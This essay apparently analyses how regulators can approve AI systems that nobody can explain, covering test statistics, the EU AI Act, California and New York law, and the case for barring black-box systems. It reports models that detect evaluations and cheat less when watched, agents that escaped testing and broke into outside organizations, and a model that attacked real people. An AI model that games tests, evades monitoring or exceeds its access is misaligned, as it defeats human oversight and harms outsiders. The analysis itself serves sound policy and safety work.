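| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

EASA's limit for machine learning falls between the first two rows, roughly where testing alone stops being practical. EASA, however, attributes the limit to a lack of experience and accepted methods for the most critical uses.

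A clean run of 30,000 tests is hard to achieve even for a system that deserves approval. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the rate the regulator allows, it would have only a 22 percent chance of passing all of them. After one failure, the company would need about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim. It may be tempted to repeat the run until one is clean and report only that one. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing one run, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. A regulator should therefore approve the test plan in advance and see every result.

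The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose the company writes its 30,000 descriptions in clear English, but 5 percent of real patients write in a mixture of two languages, and the assistant gives 1 in 50 of them dangerous advice. Those patients alone bring the overall failure rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and even another million tests in clear English would not reveal it. The regulator would also learn much less from thousands of slightly reworded versions of a few patients' stories than from the same number of different patients, because the tests would not be independent.

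### Models that recognize tests

The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Drugs satisfy this assumption, since being in a trial doesn't change how a molecule acts on a patient. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated it because engineers had written software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Investigators could look for that software and for the people responsible. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code that causes the difference.

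The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

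The 96 percent figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that read the model's internal state, comes closer to measuring that. It found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a substantive choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

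*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a regulator who had seen only the 7 percent result would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that sentence.

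Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what to do after a warning or a restriction, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and misstating the purpose made them substantially worse. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. A regulator therefore cannot simply assume that test scores are too high and adjust them downward.

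Chinese models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. The research came from Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, which gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 percent for this awareness, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

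Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. On that view, a developer could not dismiss a failed test on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested.

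A clean test result could be much weaker evidence if the AI system suspects it is being tested. Suppose a company runs 30,000 tests to see whether an agent will misuse its access to a customer's computers. The tests find no misuse, but the agent suspects a test in 96 percent of them. In the worst case, this suspicion always makes it behave well and rarely arises in real use. Only the other 1,200 tests would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 400 bound also assumes that those 1,200 tests are typical of real use.

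The worst case is much less plausible for the triage assistant. The company can test it on real patients' messages, with names removed, which give the model few clues that it is being tested. The model also has no obvious reason to give real patients worse medical advice than it gives in tests. Approving the assistant on test results remains reasonable, provided the company keeps checking its advice after release.

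For an agent with broad access to other people's systems, a regulator would also need evidence from real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between its tests and real use, but nobody can measure that difference for a new model until people are using it. A regulator could first approve the agent for a few customers, with limited access and close monitoring, and allow wider use only if it behaved as it had in the tests.

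## What AI statutes require of developers

A regulator can approve the triage assistant on its test results without knowing how the model works, and the first AI-specific statutes mostly take the same approach. A statute could require developers to explain their systems' outputs, to give users enough information to interpret them, or only to document how they manage risks. The main laws in the European Union, California and New York all require this documentation, but none requires developers to explain how a model produced an output.

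| Law | Explanation of outputs | Information that helps users interpret outputs | Documented risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only where the system can provide it | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | In part: companies that build on a model must learn its capabilities and limits | Yes, for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, and large developers must publish how they do it |
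| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, much as in California |

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but the duty to explain falls on whoever used the system, not on its developer.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Annex I lists the product safety laws that can make AI in a product high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A hospital or bank that uses the system is a deployer. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and the assistant may also be a medical device, so the triage company should expect these rules to apply.

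Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. For example, the company could decide to release the assistant only if it gives dangerous advice to fewer than 1 in 10,000 heart attack patients. The company would have to justify that threshold, but Article 9 would not require it to explain how the network works.

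Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance "in those respects". This wording seems to require a stable level of accuracy, not identical answers, so an assistant that answers the same message differently on different days could still be consistent.

The dispute about explanation is mostly about Article 13. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the current text, which requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and the known or foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", which implies that not every system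 must have that ability.

Suppose a hospital uses a version of the assistant that gives nurses an urgency score from 0 to 100. A nurse can do little with a score of 62 alone. If the instructions stated that 8 percent of test patients scoring between 60 and 65 needed emergency treatment, and that the scores were less reliable for patients over 80, she could interpret the 62 and use it sensibly, even though nobody could tell her how the network had computed it.

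A stricter reading is possible because Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. The nurse may see that a patient's lips are blue and want to know whether the system took this into account. She can disregard a score without knowing the reasons for it, but it is harder to know when she should. Selbst had the same concern about doctors. However, Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", so a provider probably does not have to supply one that does not yet exist.

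The company must also write technical documentation for regulators. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's general logic, the reasons for the main design choices, and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" more likely means the main inputs and settings, which a developer can describe, than a network's individual weights. A large model has billions of weights, and no developer could explain the relevance of each one.

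### Whether the Act bans unexplainable systems

The AI Act does not ban systems just because nobody can explain them. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. This year legislators added to the list AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), selling a system that is not intended to generate such material is prohibited only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator can check both conditions without an explanation of the model.

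Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system whose output deployers cannot interpret at all would violate Article 13, and its provider could not lawfully sell it for high-risk uses. A provider that cannot explain its system may also struggle to convince a regulator that it has found the main risks, though it can try to do so with tests. The Act does not require providers to replace a neural network with an interpretable model.

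### When the rules apply

The European Union's high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that deadline. It cites the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
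| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on sale when the requirements take effect is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining, which changes only the weights, counts as a design change.

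The requirements for medical devices may also be reduced. The regulation lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where existing product safety rules protect people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the details by August 2027.

Under one amendment, when a company turns somebody else's chatbot into a high-risk system, the original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted access for testing. The provider does not have to explain why the failures happen. It can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

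### What general-purpose developers must know about their models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, its provider must document the model's training and testing, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

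Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", generally the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and keep it secure. It must also report serious incidents and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

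The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter requires signatories to examine what a model can do, what it tends to do (such as deceive people), and what tools and access it will have. They must look in particular at four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators must use methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities during a test. Before release, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong.

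These requirements concern predicting and controlling a model's behavior, not explaining it. A developer's inability to explain its model matters indirectly, because the Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment. A company that can only test its model, and suspects that the model can detect when it is being tested, should leave a larger margin than one that can confirm its results by other means. The Code does not specify how much larger, so the AI Office will have to judge each company's reasoning.

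The Code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These assignments can matter in practice, as one of this year's incidents depended partly on who decided that a test could continue.

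### The Commission's powers and the first enforcement test

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

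The Commission's power to evaluate models matters most when developers cannot explain them, because the Commission can run its own tests. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's questions. A company may answer that it does not know why its model did something if that is true, but not if it has an internal report that identifies the likely cause.

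The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of testing at OpenAI and Anthropic this summer. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Virkkunen, and a company can answer all of them without explaining why an agent acted as it did.

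Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach may be more useful to investigators than any explanation of the model. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that an internal team had noticed models getting out of their test environment in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response.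 Given this account, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### The exemption for research and testing

The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, its developer has no Article 55 duties for it. Lawyers raised this objection in October because both companies' incidents happened during testing.

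Bloomberg's sources instead say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view because it refers to systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. A defense lawyer could answer that this means risks in a *released* model that come from how the company developed it, such as poor training data. That reading gives the word "development" a purpose without overriding the exemption.

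The Commission could also argue that a company had already put the model to use. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for certain purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that used an unreleased model to write its own software might therefore have to comply. This argument is weaker if the model was only being evaluated. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reads the exemption as covering work before any deployment, internal or external, though it considers the treatment of internal use of general-purpose models somewhat uncertain.

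Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agents attack real companies.

Whether a developer must report an incident under the EU AI Act may depend on which model did what. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. More than one model was involved, and Constantin notes that the reporting rules may not cover the one that carried out most of the activity. An incident involving only unreleased models would be the hardest case for the Commission.

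On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument about models they had never released or put to use. But that reading produces a strange result, since an agent can harm outsiders just as badly before release as afterwards. The European Commission's guidelines do not settle the matter. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI may also have a defense based on timing, because its agents broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could issue fines, though the duties themselves had applied for almost a year.

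### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

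SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. The framework it requires must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that entered another company's computers and copied private code, without injuring anyone, might not qualify. Where the duty applies, the developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident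 qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it does not have to explain the model's behavior.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought the two closer, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and both states' penalties are small compared with a fine of 3 percent of turnover.

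SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As with advertising, a developer needs good evidence before claiming in its framework that its tools reliably detect deception by reading the model's internal state.

### Reporting an incident whose cause nobody knows

Mandatory incident reporting for these models is recent. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

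The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A computer intrusion does not obviously meet this definition unless it causes one of these harms. The Code fills part of this gap by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

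A company does not need to know what caused an incident before reporting it. Under the rules for high-risk systems, the deadline starts once a provider sees a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident, and the provider may submit an incomplete report first (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. If the triage assistant is a medical device, the company would instead report injuries under the EU's medical device rules, which also allow an incomplete first report.

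The Code requires a "root cause analysis" for general-purpose models, which it describes as an account of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer can find most of this information in its logs, so the analysis requires less explanation than its name suggests.

The triage company could write an honest report along these lines.

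| Part of the report | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Event | "The assistant told a man with symptoms of a heart attack to rest. The delay in treatment injured him." |
| System | "We have kept the full log, the model version, its settings and our instructions to it." |
| Evidence of a link | "We replayed his side of the conversation 1,000 times. The assistant gave the same dangerous advice 4 times." |
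| Causes ruled out | "The model file is intact, and his messages reached the model unchanged." |
| What remains unknown | "We do not know which internal process led to the advice. We searched the training data and compared the right and wrong replays, but found no cause." |
| Action taken | "Every user who reports chest pain now sees advice to seek emergency care." |
| Remaining risk | "This rule will miss patients who have a heart attack without chest pain." |
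| Next step | "We are testing other descriptions of heart attacks and will send the results within four weeks." |

The company should not call the error "isolated", because the replays show that it can happen again. It also should not say it has "fixed" the model when it has only put a rule in front of it. "Cause unknown" is much more credible when the report lists what the engineers tried.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach shows how much a developer can find out without tracing a calculation through the network. Besides the missed alerts, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. As with the goblins, this helps explain a general tendency, but not why one agent took a particular step. The AI Office can also check this explanation, since OpenAI can change the rewards and measure whether its agents behave differently.

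Companies may still hesitate to write so openly, because an injured patient's lawyer could ask for the incident report. The Commission's reporting template does make clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

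## Whether systems that cannot be explained should be barred from use

None of the main AI statutes makes an explanation a condition of sale, so a company can report an incident, state that the cause is unknown and keep its product on the market. Some people think the law should require an explanation. *AI in the UK*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed such a rule. The committee considered it "not acceptable" to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, which nobody could yet explain thoroughly.

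Several witnesses had taken a different view. Some thought it unrealistic to expect more of AI than of human decision-makers, whose reasoning can also be impossible to follow. A group from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems that passed standardized tests, regardless of how they worked. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought society could accept a system that nobody could explain in advance if its benefits were large and money could make up for the losses, but not if it put fundamental rights at risk.

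The UK's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (June 2018) warns that overemphasizing transparency could deter the use of AI and deny patients an important part of their care. The health department was worried because many of the most important medical uses would rely on deep learning. It preferred to "mitigate or bypass the black box problem" with counterfactuals and information about how much weight an algorithm gave each input.

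Those are post-hoc explanations, and the committee had not said whether they would be full and satisfactory. This matters more now than in 2018 because a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for anything it does. It could comply with the wording of the committee's rule without giving any true information about how it reached a decision.

### The argument for a bar

The reasoning behind such a rule has three premises:

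1. People should use a system for high-stakes decisions only if they have justified confidence in it.
2. Justified confidence requires an explanation of how the system works.
3. Nobody can explain how today's most capable systems work.

If all three premises are true, nobody should use these systems for high-stakes decisions. Few people would dispute the first. The third is roughly true of large neural networks, although developers can explain some of the networks' general tendencies. Most of the disagreement is about the second.

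In a 2018 interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, opposed letting regulators insist on explanations. In a February 2020 Twitter post, he described a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90 percent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 percent. He asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

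If an AI surgeon cures 90 percent of patients and a human surgeon cures 80 percent, banning the AI would leave 100 more people uncured out of every 1,000. But this example assumes that the 90 percent rate will hold for the next patient, which is the hardest thing to establish. It also doesn't identify who the other 10 percent are.

Suppose 1 patient in 10 has a trait nobody has identified, and the AI surgeon fails all of these patients and cures everyone else. A patient who does not know whether he has the trait should still choose the AI, because his chance of being cured is 90 percent. But at a hospital where half the patients have the trait, the AI would cure only 50 percent, and the human surgeon would be much better. If doctors could identify the trait, they could send those patients to the human surgeon, who would cure 80 percent of them. The two surgeons together would then cure 980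 patients in 1,000 instead of 900. An explanation of the AI's failures could therefore be very valuable, though doctors might also find the trait by comparing patients' records.

Now suppose that the failures come all at once. Hospitals across a country use the same AI surgeon on 1,000 patients a week, and each week there is a 1 in 10 chance that it fails every patient, perhaps because of a faulty update. The average cure rate is still 90 percent. But a nine-week trial with 9,000 patients would have a 39 percent chance of showing no failures, because all patients treated in the same week have the same outcome. Human surgeons would fail about 200 patients every week, which hospitals can plan for, but 1,000 failures in one week could overwhelm the doctors who had to treat those patients again.

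A regulator would therefore need to know more than the average result, including how results differ between hospitals and whether failures cluster. Longer trials at varied hospitals would help with both, and hospitals could install each update at a few sites first. None of this requires anyone to explain the AI surgeon's behavior, so the second premise still looks too strong.

### Evidence in place of a mechanism

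The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this case for medicine in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it works. According to *Diffused responsibility*, London thinks showing that a model is accurate and reliable should take precedence over explaining it. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the rationale a consistency argument because it holds AI models to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

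Doctors have also acted on convincing explanations that were wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. In later trials, patients lived just as long after much less drastic operations.

But evidence that a system works has to apply to the way it will be used. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered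 those patients. The researchers did not use the network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, because the prediction was accurate. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice might have revealed it, but some patients with asthma could have died first. Reading a model can therefore be a safer way to find some faults than running a trial.

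*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) objects to the comparison with drugs for another reason. It points out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because operators need some knowledge of the inner workings to control the ways the machine can fail. This is a good argument for training users and telling them about known failures, but a weaker one for barring systems that cannot be explained, because a radiographer does not need a separate explanation of how the machine produced each image.

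The most serious difference from drugs is that some AI models recognize tests and behave differently in them. Suppose the AI surgeon in Hinton's example cures only 40 percent of patients if its test results are misleading. It is still the better choice as long as the chance that they are misleading is below 1 in 5. If the results came from operations on real patients, the chance is probably far lower. It may be impossible to show that the chance is that low for an agent that has access to other companies' computers and often suspects it is being tested.

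So the second premise is false for the surgeon but closer to true for the agent. Even with the agent, a regulator can also gain confidence without an explanation, by watching how it behaves in limited real use.

### Interpretable models that perform as well

Part of the case for a bar does not depend on that premise. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an interpretable model performs just as well, a bar sacrifices no performance, and the choice Hinton described does not arise.

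One of Rudin's examples is an alternative to COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis a high risk before his sentencing in Wisconsin. The alternative predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin expects such simple alternatives to be common because many different models usually fit noisy data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

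*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, doubts that anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, a task may lack a good interpretable model only because nobody has tried to build one.

Later comparisons support Rudin for some kinds of data. François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens tested interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 standard datasets. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that the two were similarly accurate on almost 70 percent of them. Evgeniou had told *The Edge Malaysia* in 2021 that the gap tended to be small on simpler datasets but was sometimes significant on others, and that black boxes were "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging".

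Her argument is therefore strong for credit scores and predictions of reoffending, where the input is a short list of facts about a person. It is much weaker for scans, and it hardly applies to a triage assistant that has to understand whatever a patient types. A decision tree could replace the assistant only if patients answered fixed questions.

Rudin proposed two possible rules. One would prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This second rule would take little effort to follow and would give courts and regulators a comparison that few companies now publish.

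### Contesting a decision

A person may deserve reasons for a decision even if it is accurate. *“Just” Accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources. Someone who loses a place on a treatment program may want to check that the hospital considered the right facts and treated her like everyone else, and she cannot check this from the system's average accuracy, even if it is high.

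*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses cases in which doctors want to end treatment that they think can no longer help. Families often dispute such decisions because they do not know whether the doctors believe treatment is hopeless or want to save resources for other patients. The hospital can tell them which without explaining its AI system. But if it says treatment is hopeless because the system estimated a 2 percent chance of survival, the family will want to know why the estimate is not 20 percent.

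Barring a system that cannot be explained would help people object to decisions only if they got better reasons from whatever replaced it. European courts already require companies to say how they used a person's data in an automated decision, which is possible for many neural networks. A legislature could go further and require a human to reconsider the case on its merits. It could bar these systems only from decisions where neither the explanation nor the review gives people a real chance to object.

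The public seems to care more about explanations in some settings than in others. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in England, with 18 members each, to weigh accuracy against explainability. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. Thirty-six people are too few to settle the question, but their answers fit rules that vary by use better than a single rule for all uses. The answers also count somewhat against *“Just” Accuracy?*, since matching kidneys to patients allocates a scarce resource.

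### Holding someone responsible

Another argument for barring these systems is that someone must answer for a bad decision, and no one can if no one understood it. A doctor may have relied on the system and the hospital on its maker, while the maker did not know the system would behave as it did. *Diffused responsibility* examines this problem for doctors who use AI to support clinical decisions, and considers a hypothetical "digital tumor board" that advises on cancer treatment.

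Courts and tribunals can decide who pays for harm without an explanation of the system's behavior. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer without asking how the software had produced it, and product liability law does not require anyone to have understood the defect. People can also blame a developer for releasing a system it could not control, or a hospital for using one without checking its record. No one may be to blame for the particular mistake, as is often true when a drug causes a rare reaction.

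If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every recommendation an AI system makes but gives her no way to tell the good ones from the bad, she becomes responsible for errors she could not have caught. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should not use black boxes in this way, because caring for patients properly includes being able to explain a diagnosis and a treatment. A doctor could still use the system to decide which scans to examine first, for example, and then make a diagnosis she can explain. Making the hospital and the developer answer for the system's errors would solve the problem of misplaced blame, but it would not give the patient a doctor who understood the recommendation.

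### Whether people can explain themselves

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that human decision-makers offer better explanations. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, questions this assumption and argues that critics hold AI to a double standard. People accept a judge's stated reasons without asking her to describe what happened in her brain, and the paper argues that they should not demand a deeper kind of explanation from a machine.

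Those stated reasons may not be the real ones. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Shoppers said they had chosen based on quality, and none mentioned position. A rule that required a faithful explanation of every important decision would therefore disqualify people too.

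Humans still have some advantages. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that one can talk with a person about an opaque decision and probe the parts that matter. One can now question a chatbot too, but it may invent reasons, as the shoppers did, and people have had much less practice judging when a chatbot does this than when a person does. Human mistakes are also more varied, whereas a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake in the same week.

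The comparison with people is therefore enough to reject a blanket demand for faithful explanations, but it does not show that society should trust an AI system as much as a person with the same average record. It also does not excuse a company that gives no reasons at all, because judges and officials usually have to give some.

Explanations can also make decisions worse. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price from two facts about the apartment, while others saw only the result. Those who could see the calculation were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had more information to process. This complicates Rudin's argument, because the model was interpretable. *Towards a Science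 of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such studies, also cites work in which explanations did not help people detect software's mistakes in classifying toxic comments.

Other experiments had better results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers inspecting products and radiologists examining chest X-rays did better overall with explanations than with a black box, and worked no more slowly. Radiologists found about 90 percent of the diseased lungs with or without explanations. The explanations may have helped because they marked areas of the image, which an expert can check at a glance. A law that required an explanation with every output would not guarantee this benefit, so a regulator should ask for evidence that users catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

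### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals for restricting AI mostly concern control, testing and preparation. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, come closest to a bar. They worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They rank AI systems on five levels according to how much control people have ceded:

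| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and how |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

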